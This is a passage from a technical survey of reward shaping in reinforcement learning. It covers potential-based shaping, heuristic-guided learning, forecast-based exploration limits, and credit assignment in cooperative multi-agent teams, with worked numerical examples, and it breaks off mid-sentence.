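The guarantee behind potential-based shaping covers only the policy the agent ends up with, so it holds whether the potential speeds up learning or slows it down. Suppose an agent must take ten steps forward along a corridor to find the exit, and it chooses between forward and back at random 10% of the time. If the potential makes forward look better, the agent goes forward with probability 0.95 and walks straight to the exit about 60% of the time. If the potential makes back look better, the agent goes forward with probability 0.05, and the chance of ten forward steps in a row is about one in ten trillion. The actual chance would be higher, because the agent would correct some of its wrong values along the way.

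*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) studies when simple exploration such as epsilon-greedy is fast enough. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. The paper's measure of difficulty combines how much better some other policy is than the current one with how rarely the exploring agent reaches the states that would reveal the difference. When a table can hold all the values, potential-based shaping changes neither quantity, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. The guarantee is therefore the same for a good potential as for a bad one.

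### What a potential does to a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After an episode, they change the policy's parameters by

Σ ψ(s_t, a_t) G_t

where G_t is the return from step t onwards and ψ is the direction that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, shaping replaces G_t with G_t − Φ(s_t). Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that this leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of the actions in a state always sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and the average of ψ over the policy's choices is zero. Subtracting the same number from every return in that state therefore has no effect on average.

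Shaping can still change how much the updates vary from episode to episode. In the left-right example, where left is worth 6 and right is worth 9, suppose the policy has one parameter and currently picks each action half the time. Then ψ is 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left.

| Potential at the start | Update after right | Update after left | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 4.5 | −3 | 0.75 | 14.1 |
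| 9 (the correct value) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 20 | −5.5 | 7 | 0.75 | 39.1 |
| −20 | 14.5 | −13 | 0.75 | 189.1 |

Any potential between 0 and 15 reduces the variance here, so the forecast can be up to 9 too low or 6 too high without increasing it. This margin is wide, but it depends on the current policy, because the upper limit of 15 is twice the average return that the policy gets now. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues point out that even the optimal value function can exceed this limit early in training, when the agent is still far from optimal. If an agent gets about 1 from a state where the best policy would get 9, a perfect forecast of the best return makes its updates noisier. Many policy-gradient methods also subtract a learned estimate of the return, which leaves less variance for a potential to remove.

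Their experiments don't test this result cleanly, because the potentials also depended on the agent's actions. They do show that action-dependent potentials can do harm when the potential isn't added back. On Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, agents given correct advice about actions scored about 9, while agents given misleading advice scored 500.

### A good forecast with the wrong offset

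For Q-learning, a forecast can rank every state correctly and still fail to help. Müller and Kudenko examine why in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If all Q-values start at the same number Q₀, the first update of an ordinary step raises its entry only if

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

With the ideal potential, Φ = V*, the left side is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. If the entries start at 1, trying even the best action lowers its entry, so the agent goes on to try all the others. If they start at −1, a poor action can look better than untried actions, and the agent may keep repeating it. In a 25-by-25 grid, neither of these agents converged within 100,000 steps, even with a perfect forecast. An agent whose entries started at 0 converged quickly.

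The remedy is to add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except final ones, which adds b to every ordinary reward without changing the forecast's ranking of those states. Müller and Kudenko choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, so the right side of the condition no longer matters. With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and Q-values that start at zero, b is 1 and the potential of every non-final state falls by 20.

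In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, agents converged within 250,000 steps only if b had the right value. With a reward of −1 per step, some runs with the right value converged very quickly and others did not converge at all. Lowering the potentials by 20 also gives the agent a reward of about 20 for reaching any final state, including the state it is in when time runs out, and some agents learned to return to the state where time had run out.

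The scale of the potential also matters. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and the potential just before it is 3, the agent receives 1 − 3 = −2 the first time it reaches the goal, so reaching it initially appears harmful. A large positive potential can also penalize progress. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, a step must raise the potential by more than 1.01 for the shaping reward to be positive.

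In a 2025 experiment, Müller and Kudenko also tested a neural network learner on Mountain Car, where a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to build momentum by going back and forth. They used the car's speed as the potential, which is a flawed guide because the car must slow down each time it turns around. Even with this crude forecast, the agents solved the task reliably when the offset b was 0 or 1, but not with the other offsets tested. They did best with 1, the theoretically recommended value for a reward of −1 per step.

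### Letting the forecast stand in for the distant future

Even with a perfect potential, an ordinary learner still tries to estimate rewards far into the future, although the forecast already contains that information. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent rely on the forecast for the distant future and learn only the near future itself. Given a forecast h of the best return from each state, the agent trains on the reward

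r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

and uses the discount factor λγ instead of γ. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the forecast disappears and the agent faces the original task. At λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and trusts the forecast for everything after that. In between, the value of the next state is a mixture, with weight λ on the agent's own estimate and 1 − λ on the forecast.

The smaller discount stops the first part from keeping the agent in the corridor forever, as the similar bonus did. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, leaving the last square still earns 1. Stepping back to the middle square, which is worth 0.9, earns 0.45 × 0.9 from the forecast and at most another 0.45 × 0.9 from what follows. That is at most 0.81 in total, so the agent leaves. The method is equivalent to potential-based shaping in which the shaping term uses the original γ and the learner uses λγ. Such a mismatch is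 usually an error, but here it is deliberate, and its effect depends on the quality of the forecast.

Cheng and colleagues split the return that a policy loses into two parts:

V* − V_π = regret + bias

Regret here is the loss from not yet acting optimally in the reshaped task, which more training can reduce. Bias is the loss from solving the reshaped task instead of the original one. A smaller λ makes the regret easier to reduce, because the agent doesn't have to look as far ahead, but it can increase the bias.

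Adding the same constant to h everywhere changes neither part, so this method avoids the problem with offsets. If some constant would bring the forecast within ε of V* in every state, then

bias ≤ ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

The table shows this limit for γ = 0.9. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − λγ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look.

| λ | Discount in training | Effective horizon | Limit on the bias |
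|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 step | 100ε |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 steps | 30.25ε |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 steps | 3.6ε |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 steps | ε |

The limit is loose in the last row because the agent faces the original task and the bias is exactly zero. At λ = 0.5, the limit is strict. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, and keeping the bias below 1 requires a forecast accurate to within 0.033 in every state.

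A forecast could be less accurate than that and still do no harm, but a made-up example shows how it can do harm. At every step, an agent chooses whether to enter room A or room B next, and entering A gives slightly more reward. Both rooms offer the same choices afterwards, so their true values are equal, but the forecast underrates A by ε and overrates B by ε. With λ = 0.5, this shifts the comparison by 0.9ε per step in favor of B. If A's extra reward is just under 0.9ε, the agent chooses B every time and loses almost 9ε in total.

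### When a less accurate forecast is better

The largest error in any state is a crude measure of a forecast's quality. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten states. The agent starts in the third, with a small reward close by on the left. Going right is worse at first but yields more reward in the long run, so the best policy with γ = 0.9 always goes right. An agent that halves the discount factor and has no forecast is too short-sighted to do this.

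They then compared two forecasts, each the value function of a bad policy. One policy moved at random, and the other was the short-sighted one. The random policy had the lower return from the starting state, so its forecast was further from the truth there. But its values followed the same trend as the true ones, and the agent found the best policy with this forecast at λ = 0.5. With the short-sighted policy's forecast, the agent found the best policy only once λ was close enough to 1.

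A second limit on the bias explains which errors matter. It adds up two kinds of error:

- how far the forecast falls below V* along the path of the best policy, discounted by λγ per step
- how far the forecast exceeds the best value in the reshaped task along the agent's own path, discounted by γ per step

Both sums include the factor (1 − λ)γ. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, an error of ε at every step contributes at most 0.82ε for the first kind of error and 4.5ε for the second. Overestimates are also harder to rule out in advance, because the agent's path changes as it learns.

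The second sum can't be positive if the forecast is "improvable", meaning that in every state some action satisfies

r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s)

on average over the possible next states. The agent can then do at least as well as the forecast promises. The exact value function of any policy, however bad, has this property. So do forecasts from certain methods that learn from recorded data and deliberately give low values where they have little evidence. But a cautious forecast can still mislead. The short-sighted policy's value function was improvable too, and it failed because it was too low in the states that the best policy needs to pass through.

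In 2021, Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots, with 30 random seeds per condition. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, they wrote the forecast by hand, based on the arm's distance from it. For the other four robots, they trained a neural network to predict returns, using records of partly trained policies. The method sped up learning overall, but the gain was small for one robot, and another may have settled on a worse policy. Using a forecast of zero with the same schedule for λ did not help, so the learned forecasts must have contributed useful information.

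Plain potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it changed the scale of the values, to which their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, is sensitive. They also suggest that the agent still had to look as far ahead as before. They had tuned the algorithm for the unshaped reward and then tuned λ for their own method. Given Müller and Kudenko's results, a different offset might have helped the potential-based agents. The experiment still shows that a forecast useful in one form can slow learning in another.

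For a one-legged hopping robot, a constant λ of about 0.95 worked best, and performance fell when λ rose above 0.98. In the other cases, λ could increase towards 1 during training, which eventually removes the bias.

### Using a forecast to rule out places to look

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) uses the forecast to decide where exploration is unnecessary. It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that counts the number of times N the agent has tried each action in each state. UCBVI estimates where each action leads and plans with an exploration bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the agent assumes that unfamiliar actions are good until it has evidence against them. The agent eventually finds the best policy, but it may explore nearly everything first.

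Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, makes two changes. It scales the bonus by the forecast Ṽ, so promising areas attract more exploration. It also puts a ceiling on the estimated value of each state:

V̂(s) = min( max Q̂(s, a), βṼ(s) )

The maximum is over the available actions, and the factor β ≥ 1 allows for error in the forecast. The theory requires V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state, so the ceiling is never below the true value. Golowich and Moitra place a closely related condition on predictions of Q-values.

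Suppose an agent at a junction knows that the left corridor is worth 0.8. The forecast for the right corridor is 0.4 and β is 1.5, so the ceiling on its value is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Once the agent has learned where the right turn leads, it never needs to explore anything beyond it. But if the right corridor is really worth 1, the ceiling is too low, and the agent may go left forever. Increasing β to 2.5 would raise the ceiling to 1 and restore the guarantee, but it would also raise every other ceiling, so the agent could rule out less.

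Gupta, Zhai and colleagues prove a limit on regret over T episodes of H steps each. Leaving out logarithms, its main term is proportional to

HβṼ_max √(S_remaining × A × T)

Ṽ_max is the highest forecast, A is the number of actions, and S_remaining is the number of states that the forecast can't rule out. The corresponding analysis without a forecast has H² in place of HβṼ_max. In a 100-step maze with a single reward of 1, a forecast of at most 1 and a β of 1.5 reduce this factor from 10,000 to 150. Other terms in the limit grow more slowly with T but can be large at first.

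The designer doesn't have to know β in advance. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues also ran a version that tries several values and gradually uses those with the best returns more often. It did about as well as the version with a known β when the errors were moderate, but worse when they were large.

Experiments from 2022 used small mazes with a reward only at the goal, and forecasts made by multiplying each state's true value by a different random factor. Moderate errors made little difference in an open grid, where the agent could take many routes, but slowed learning considerably in corridors, where a low forecast for one state can discourage the agent from taking the only route. The forecast helped most in a maze with a second corridor that didn't lead to the goal, because the agent could skip half the maze.

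Another test used a forecast with β = 1.5 in a single-corridor maze and added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. More noise led to more regret, but even the noisiest forecast was better than none. This is surprising because the standard deviation of that noise was 1, and no true value in the maze exceeds 1. For a state worth 0.8 with an otherwise correct forecast, this noise pushes the ceiling below the true value about 39% of the time, so the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

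The corridor may have limited the harm from noisy forecasts, since it gave the agent few chances to choose the wrong branch. The noise was also independent in each state, while a neural network tends to make similar errors in similar states and could underrate a whole region. The test used one maze and three random seeds, so it is weak evidence that noisy forecasts are generally better than none.

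In a comparison using a poor forecast, an agent with the forecast added directly to its reward became trapped away from the goal, while UCBVI-Shaped reached the goal.

### Forecasts from a wrong map

Besides random noise, errors in a forecast can come from a wrong map. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. Their agent had to reach a goal in a grid of eight rooms. It first solved a simplified version in which each region was a single state, then used the value of each region as the potential for all the squares inside it.

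They chose not to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Doing so would have given every episode that missed the goal the same return, however close the agent came. In a direct comparison, keeping the final potential led to much faster learning. But keeping it can change which policy is best, so they used the learner trained on the shaped reward only to choose actions. They trained a second learner on the same experience with the true reward to get the final policy, so the usual convergence guarantee still applied.

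Cipollone and colleagues then added false passages to the map. One wrong map had a false passage from a region directly to the goal. Another had this passage and a second one leading into the same region. Learning became slower with each addition, but the agents reached the desired policy with both maps. The wrong maps were still more useful than no map, since ordinary Q-learning had not converged in a reasonable time. False passages can only make places look closer to the goal than they are, so the test covered only overestimates of value. A map with a missing passage might have had a different effect.

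*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) tests shaping when the errors come from the agent's sensors. The tasks have several stages, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office. If a sensor falsely reports that the agent has the coffee, ordinary shaping would reward the agent for the wrong stage. The paper's method estimates the probability that each event has occurred and computes the shaping signal from the agent's resulting beliefs about its progress. Although the method also had to learn the stages from the same noisy reports, it performed about as well as methods that received a handwritten description of them, and better than a network that had to remember the history itself. This supports shaping with uncertain information, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the shaping signal from that of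 knowing the stages.

### Too high or too low

The two main methods seem to need forecasts that err in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues' method works best with forecasts that are too low, while UCBVI-Shaped requires that the scaled forecast βṼ never be too low.

| Method | If the forecast is too high | If the forecast is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed potential with Q-learning | The agent wastes time on poor states until experience corrects them | The agent avoids good states until random exploration takes it there |
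| Heuristic-guided learning, with λ below 1 | The agent may keep going to overrated states | Often harmless, unless the best path looks worse than the alternatives |
| UCBVI-Shaped | The agent rules out less and explores more | The agent may never find the best policy if βṼ is below the true value |

The requirements differ because each method uses the forecast differently. In heuristic-guided learning, the forecast is part of the reward. The agent receives an inflated reward every time it enters an overrated state, so experience can't correct the error while λ stays fixed. If a state is underrated, the agent's own value estimate, which has weight λ, can make up some of the difference. In UCBVI-Shaped, the forecast sets an upper limit on the agent's value estimates. A limit that is too high leads to extra exploration, but one that is too low can override the agent's own evidence.

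The same forecast can therefore suit both methods. If a state is truly worth 10 and the forecast is 7, the forecast is low enough for the first method. With β = 1.5, it also gives the second method a ceiling of 10.5, which is high enough. A forecast of 5 would need a β of at least 2, because a β of 1.5 would give a ceiling of only 7.5.

All of this theory assumes a single learner with one true value for each state. In a team, the value also depends on the partners. A forecast of 7 might be too high while a partner is still learning and the state is worth only 3. If the partner later improves and the state becomes worth 12, the same forecast is too low, and a ceiling of 10.5 could keep the agent from taking advantage of the improvement.

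## Learned shaping signals in cooperative teams

The members of a team usually all receive the same reward, so researchers also use forecasts to estimate how much each agent contributed to it. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) describes the shared reward as a noisy signal, because an agent receives it whether or not its own action helped. Rewarding each agent only for what happens in its own part of the environment gives a clearer signal, but agents may then pursue that reward even when doing so harms the team.

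### The difference reward

The difference reward compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if one agent had acted otherwise:

D_i = G(a_i, a₋ᵢ) − G(c_i, a₋ᵢ)

G is the team reward, a_i is agent i's action, and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. The default action c_i is fixed in advance and is often to do nothing. The second term is the counterfactual.

Suppose agent 1 adds 2 to the team reward by working, agent 2 adds 10, and the default action is to rest.

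| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team reward | Difference reward for agent 1 | Difference reward for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Works | Rests | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rests | Works | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rests | Rests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If agent 1 trains on the team reward, it may get 10 for resting on one occasion and 2 for working on another, which makes resting look better. Its difference reward is always 2 for working and 0 for resting.

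In a one-step game, the counterfactual doesn't depend on agent i's own action, so subtracting it preserves the Nash equilibria, as potential-based shaping does. But it doesn't help agents find a joint action they have never tried. The two robots that must stand on two switches at once still get no reward until both happen to be in place.

### When the counterfactual is an estimate

Calculating an exact difference reward requires the reward function, or a simulator that can replay the same moment with a different action. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, also propose a version for when neither is available. They train a network R̂ to predict the team reward from the state and everyone's actions. In place of a default action, they average over the actions that agent i might have chosen:

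D̂_i = r − Σ π_i(b | s) R̂(s, b, a₋ᵢ), summing over agent i's actions b

The first term is the reward the team actually received, so only the counterfactual contains forecast errors. In the example, suppose agent 2 works and agent 1 works half the time. The correct average is 11, so agent 1 gets 1 for working and −1 for resting. If the network predicts an average of 8, agent 1 gets 4 for working and 2 for resting, so working is still better by 2.

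Estimating both terms would be riskier. Suppose the team reward is 12 when both agents work and 10 when only agent 2 works, but a network predicts 9 and 10. With rest as the default action, agent 1's estimated contribution from working would be 9 − 10 = −1, and it would learn to rest.

Castellini and colleagues state as a corollary that the estimated counterfactual leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, however wrong the network is. This holds for one-step tasks but not in general. The argument is the same as for potentials and requires that the subtracted amount not depend on the agent's action. Their algorithm sums the difference rewards from the current step to the end of the episode, and the proof treats every counterfactual in this sum as independent of the current action. But the later counterfactuals depend on later states, which the current action can influence.

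For example, an agent might first enter one of two rooms. On the next step, the team receives 10 if the agent is in the first room and 0 if it is in the second, whatever the agent does there. With a perfect network, every difference reward is therefore 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer the first room. If the network overestimates the reward in the first room as 12, entering it leads to a difference reward of −2, and the agent learns to avoid it.

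Subtracting only the current step's counterfactual from the actual return would remove this bias. The COMA method compares long-term values instead of immediate rewards, so it can account for the reward of 10 that the first room leads to. But it also estimates the value of the action the agent took, so errors in its estimates can make a bad action look good. Castellini and colleagues add that long-term values are harder to learn because the training targets keep changing, while predicting the immediate reward is ordinary regression. They report that their algorithms can significantly outperform other multi-agent policy-gradient methods, particularly in larger teams, so the bias evidently didn't prevent good results on their tasks.

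### Dividing a delayed reward

If the team receives its only reward at the end of an episode, a model can divide it among the time steps as well as the agents. In the method of Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, agent i's share for step t is

r_{i,t} = w_{i,t} × w_t × R

R is the team's final reward. The weights w_t sum to 1 over the episode, and the weights w_{i,t} sum to 1 over the agents at each step. If a team of two agents earns a final reward of 12, and the model assigns a quarter of the credit to the first step and splits it equally between the agents, each agent gets 1.5 for that step.

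The network learns from recorded episodes to predict a reward for each agent at each step, and training reduces the gap between the sum of these predictions and the actual team reward. The network's input also includes how the episode ended, so it can credit the same action differently in a win and a loss. A correct total doesn't guarantee that credit is divided correctly, because once the weights are normalised, the shares add up to R even if all the credit goes to an agent that did nothing.

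Kapoor and colleagues claim that their method preserves the best policies, because it is consistent with potential-based shaping, and that it also preserves the direction of the policy-gradient update. As stated, neither guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, but normalised weights don't by themselves protect an individual learner from a wrong division of the reward.

Suppose agent 1 can choose X, which gives the team 10, or Y, which gives it 8. The model assigns 30% of the credit to agent 1 after X and 90% after Y. Each agent trains on the team reward plus its own share, so agent 1 gets 10 + 3 = 13 for X and 8 + 7.2 = 15.2 for Y. This changes agent 1's best action from X to Y, and changes the direction of its update. A potential-based signal would have added the same amount to both options.

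If one controller maximised the sum of both agents' rewards, it would still choose X, by 30 to 24, because the shares always add up to the team reward. Individual learners would also choose X if their shares were fixed. With a fixed 50% share, agent 1 would get 15 for X and 12 for Y. But fixed shares would defeat the purpose of a model meant to recognise who contributed. With discounting, moving credit to an earlier step makes it worth more, which can distort the comparison even if each agent's share is fixed.

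In simplified StarCraft battles and simulated football, Kapoor and colleagues' agents learned faster and performed better in the end than agents using two earlier redistribution methods, AREL and STAS. These results are evidence for the system as a whole but don't show whether the credit was accurate. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also presents TAR², leaves open whether such a model transfers to teams larger than the one it was trained on.

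*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses imperfect credit more directly. It derives each agent's signal from a reward model fitted to final outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which these signals produce the same gradient as the learned team reward, and bounds the difference when those conditions don't hold. The analysis covers errors in dividing the learned reward among agents, but apparently not errors in the learned reward itself.

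### Learning a reward from rankings

Abboud and Gal's ARMS learns from comparisons between segments of experience, without having to divide a total. It compares the true reward an agent received in two 16-step segments, then trains a network to assign a higher total to the segment with more true reward. The network takes only one agent's local observation as input and outputs a reward for each of that agent's five possible actions. All agents share the network, and its output replaces the true reward during training.

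Abboud and Gal tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid where agents repeatedly had to reach new goals without colliding. The agents earned 0.01 for each waypoint on their planned routes, but the environment delivered these rewards only every 10, 20 or 30 steps. One baseline used no shaping, and the other used a potential based on the distance to the goal along grid lines. The table shows the total waypoint reward for independent learners at the end of training, averaged over ten random seeds.

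| Agents | Steps between payments | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

When the environment paid the reward immediately, ARMS had no advantage.

The ARMS agents collected far more reward but hardly ever reached their goals. With the exploration setting used for the table, teams of 8 reached 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal every two 256-step episodes. They still earned waypoint rewards through the back-and-forth movement described earlier. The learned signal was trained to rank behaviour the same way as the environment's reward, which was a poor measure of success.

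With much more exploration, independent learners trained with ARMS in teams of 32 reached 0.118 goals per step, or about 30 per episode. Abboud and Gal don't give goal rates for agents trained without ARMS, so these figures don't show whether ARMS helped agents reach goals. On 50 new maps, teams of 32 had 7.77 collisions per step without shaping, 6.62 with the distance potential, and 4.27 with ARMS.

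Changing the delay between rewards indirectly tests the effect of the learned reward's accuracy, which Abboud and Gal didn't vary directly. If the segments start at random times, about 20% contain no reward when the environment gives one every 20 steps, and about 47% contain none when it gives one every 30. The ARMS agents never train on the true reward, so a longer delay can affect them only through the learned one. Their score fell by 20% as the interval rose from 10 to 30 steps, while the score without shaping fell by 53%. The learned reward apparently became worse but remained useful.

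### Asking a pretrained model

A designer can also get a forecast from a model trained on other data, which may be useful before the team has earned any reward. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of 11 simulated footballers, whose only reward comes from scoring goals. At every step, a program draws the positions on the pitch as a diagram. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then measures how well the diagram fits a sentence such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack."

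This score is the potential and is set to zero at the end of the episode. The shaping signal has a weight of 0.5. After every 50 rounds of training, a larger vision-language model examines a replay and the recent scores, then chooses the next sentence from a list of seven.

Ma and colleagues compared their vision-based method with MAPPO, a common policy-gradient method for teams, and with two similar algorithms. They also combined MAPPO with a potential that estimated the chance of scoring from each part of the pitch, based on data from the 2018 World Cup. Against weak opponents, the vision-based method had the highest final win rate but learned more slowly than most of the baselines. Against strong opponents, most of the baselines stopped improving after about 15 million of the 28 million training steps, while the vision-based method went on to reach a clearly higher win rate. With the baselines,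 one player typically dribbled towards the goal while the others ran to the edge of the pitch.

Ma and colleagues present the win rates only as curves, and an additional test with four controlled players used a single random seed. The World Cup potential had a weight of only 0.02, so differences in scale may explain some of its disadvantage.

The experiments varied the weight and the sentences, but not the accuracy of the scores. A weight of 1 led to a low win rate, and 0.5 worked better than 0.1. When the sentence stayed fixed, it influenced the style of play. For example, a sentence about attacking led to many shots, and one about dribbling led to many passes. Since a fixed potential doesn't change the game's equilibria, the teams had either settled in different ones or not finished learning. The rise in scores during training isn't evidence that they were accurate, because agents could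 also raise them by finding formations that merely look like an attack in the diagram.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, ask a pretrained model an easier question. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the camera images of two robots and judges which one is contributing more to the team. The program asks about each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, because the order can influence the answer. It then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, in which

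P(i is preferred to j) = exp(c_i) / (exp(c_i) + exp(c_j))

The agents' potentials are the softmax, over the team, of the scores c_i that best fit the comparisons, so they sum to 1. If the model ranks the first of two robots higher in three out of four comparisons, the potentials are 0.75 and 0.25. If the next set of comparisons is evenly split and the discount factor is 0.99, the first robot's shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.255 and the second's is 0.245. One robot's potential can therefore rise only if another's falls, even when both have done well.

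Wang and colleagues justify the changing potential with Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 proof and Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion method, but the conversion method can change which policy is best.

They tested the system on three tasks with simulated robots. Two robots had to pass through a doorway, three had to herd sheep into another room, and four had to collect balls. Robots whose batteries ran out disappeared for a while, so the team size kept changing. The true reward was 1 for completing the task and −1 for a collision or running out of time.

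After 50 million steps, the robots succeeded in 52%, 68% and 46% of attempts, compared with 2%, 6% and 3% for MAPPO alone. All the other baselines, including COMA and Ma and colleagues' method, stayed below 50% on every task. When Gemini scored each robot directly instead of comparing pairs, the results were less stable and worse overall, though the two approaches performed about equally well in Overcooked. The comparisons increased training time from about 16 hours to 30, but the robots don't need them after training.

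### Varying the quality of the forecast

Most of these experiments compare a learned signal with no signal or with another method. Wang and colleagues also repeated the training with five models supplying the comparisons. To measure accuracy, they checked each model's answers against a detailed reward function that the robots never trained on. GPT-5.1 was right 72% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%, and three smaller versions of Qwen3-VL 52%, 45% and 43%. Random guessing among the three possible answers, including a tie, would be right about a third of the time.

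The robots succeeded more often when the comparisons came from a more accurate model. Asking for more comparisons also helped, especially with the less accurate models. Wang and colleagues report these success rates only in graphs, but their results are still more informative than a test of whether shaping helps at all.

Repeated questions can correct only some errors. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the scores is at most proportional to 1/√K for K comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve this limit. This error is measured against the model's own underlying preferences, not the robots' true contributions. If a model consistently gives too much credit to the robot nearest the door, more questions won't correct that mistake. The models made most of their mistakes when all the robots faced a wall, and asking again adds no information to those images.

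The five models also differ in more than accuracy, and Wang and colleagues measured accuracy during training, so each model was tested on the situations its own robots had reached. Accuracy also varied between settings, with the largest Qwen model right 48% of the time in the original doorway task and 71% of the time in a later version. The later version used a scanned copy of a real room and 16 comparisons per decision, and robots trained in it succeeded in 16 of 25 trials in the real room.

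*MASTARS* (2026) describes a more controlled test, although its forecast guides data augmentation, not reward shaping. The method generates additional examples from recorded team behaviour, and agents then train on these examples without further access to the environment. A value function identifies the most promising moment in each agent's recording. The method keeps everything up to that moment and generates a new continuation. The timing of these moments determines the order in which it processes the agents.

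The researchers tested sensitivity to errors by multiplying each value by a random factor, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 at the highest noise level. The table shows average scores over three small simulated tasks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original recordings only | 30.56 |
| Augmented, without using values to choose where to start | 33.34 |
| Augmented, with noisy values | 34.50–35.40 |
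| Augmented, with the learned values | 41.10 |

Augmentation with noisy values still beat the original data, which *MASTARS* presents as evidence of robustness. But the noise removed 54% to 63% of the improvement. The scores with noise were only one or two points above those from augmentation that chose starting points without using values, so most of the remaining benefit may have come from the additional data.

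Noise of 20% can do this much damage because the method uses only the ranking of the values. If two moments are worth 0.95 and 0.90, a small error can reverse their order. Errors in the rewards attached to the generated examples did less harm, perhaps because independent errors partly average out during training. Random changes of up to 30% in those rewards lowered the score to 37.43.

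## Forecasts of agents that are themselves learning

Many of the errors in the previous section came from the forecasting model, as when a vision-language model misjudged an image. A forecast of what other agents will do can also be wrong when the model fits its data perfectly, because the other agents have since changed the policies that produced the data. Acting on the forecast can make them change their policies again.

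Suppose a partner's probability of turning left rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 1,000 episodes. A model that estimates this probability from all the episodes will put it at about 0.5, although the partner now turns left 80% of the time. Using only the last 100 episodes brings the estimate to about 0.77 but raises its standard error from about 0.015 to 0.04. The designer has to choose between outdated data and noisy estimates. Recomputing the shaping rewards in a replay buffer fixes outdated potentials, but it doesn't help here because the recorded actions are out of date.

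### When both agents act on the same kind of forecast

Two robots choose between two chargers in every round. Each gets a reward of 1 if they choose different chargers and nothing if they choose the same one. Each robot predicts that the other will repeat its last choice, and chooses the charger that would then be free. In the first round, both happen to choose the left charger.

| Round | Each robot's forecast of the other | What both robots do | Reward for each |
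|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Left | 0 |
| 2 | Left | Right | 0 |
| 3 | Right | Left | 0 |
| 4 | Left | Right | 0 |

Each forecast matches the last round but is wrong about the next one. If only one robot used the forecast while the other kept going left, the forecast would be right and both robots would get a reward of 1. If a designer added a bonus for going to the charger predicted to be free, both robots would receive it in every round from the second onwards, even though they never charge.

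More data doesn't solve this. Suppose each robot predicts from all past rounds, and goes left when the other has chosen both sides equally often. The robots still alternate together. Each robot's forecast that the other will go left approaches 50%, which matches how often the other does, but the robots collide every round. Two robots that tossed coins would avoid each other in half the rounds. With the original forecast, a little randomness is enough to end the cycle. If one robot happens to stay where it is, the two end up at different chargers, and both forecasts are correct from then on.

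Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games, perfectly rational players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs may be unable to learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning method they use. When a player acts on its prediction, the opponent observes the action and may change its behavior, which makes the prediction wrong. The result doesn't apply to teammates who know that they share a reward, because they aren't uncertain about each other's payoffs.

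Some methods try to anticipate how a partner will learn, as well as what it will do next. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two of them. LOLA gives an agent an explicit model of how its actions affect its opponent's policy updates, while M-FOS learns to influence those updates without such a model.

### Rewards for influencing others

The best-known reward based on predictions of other agents comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It pays an agent for changing what others do. The agent trains on αe + βc, where e is the true reward, c is its influence, and α and β are weights. For one partner,

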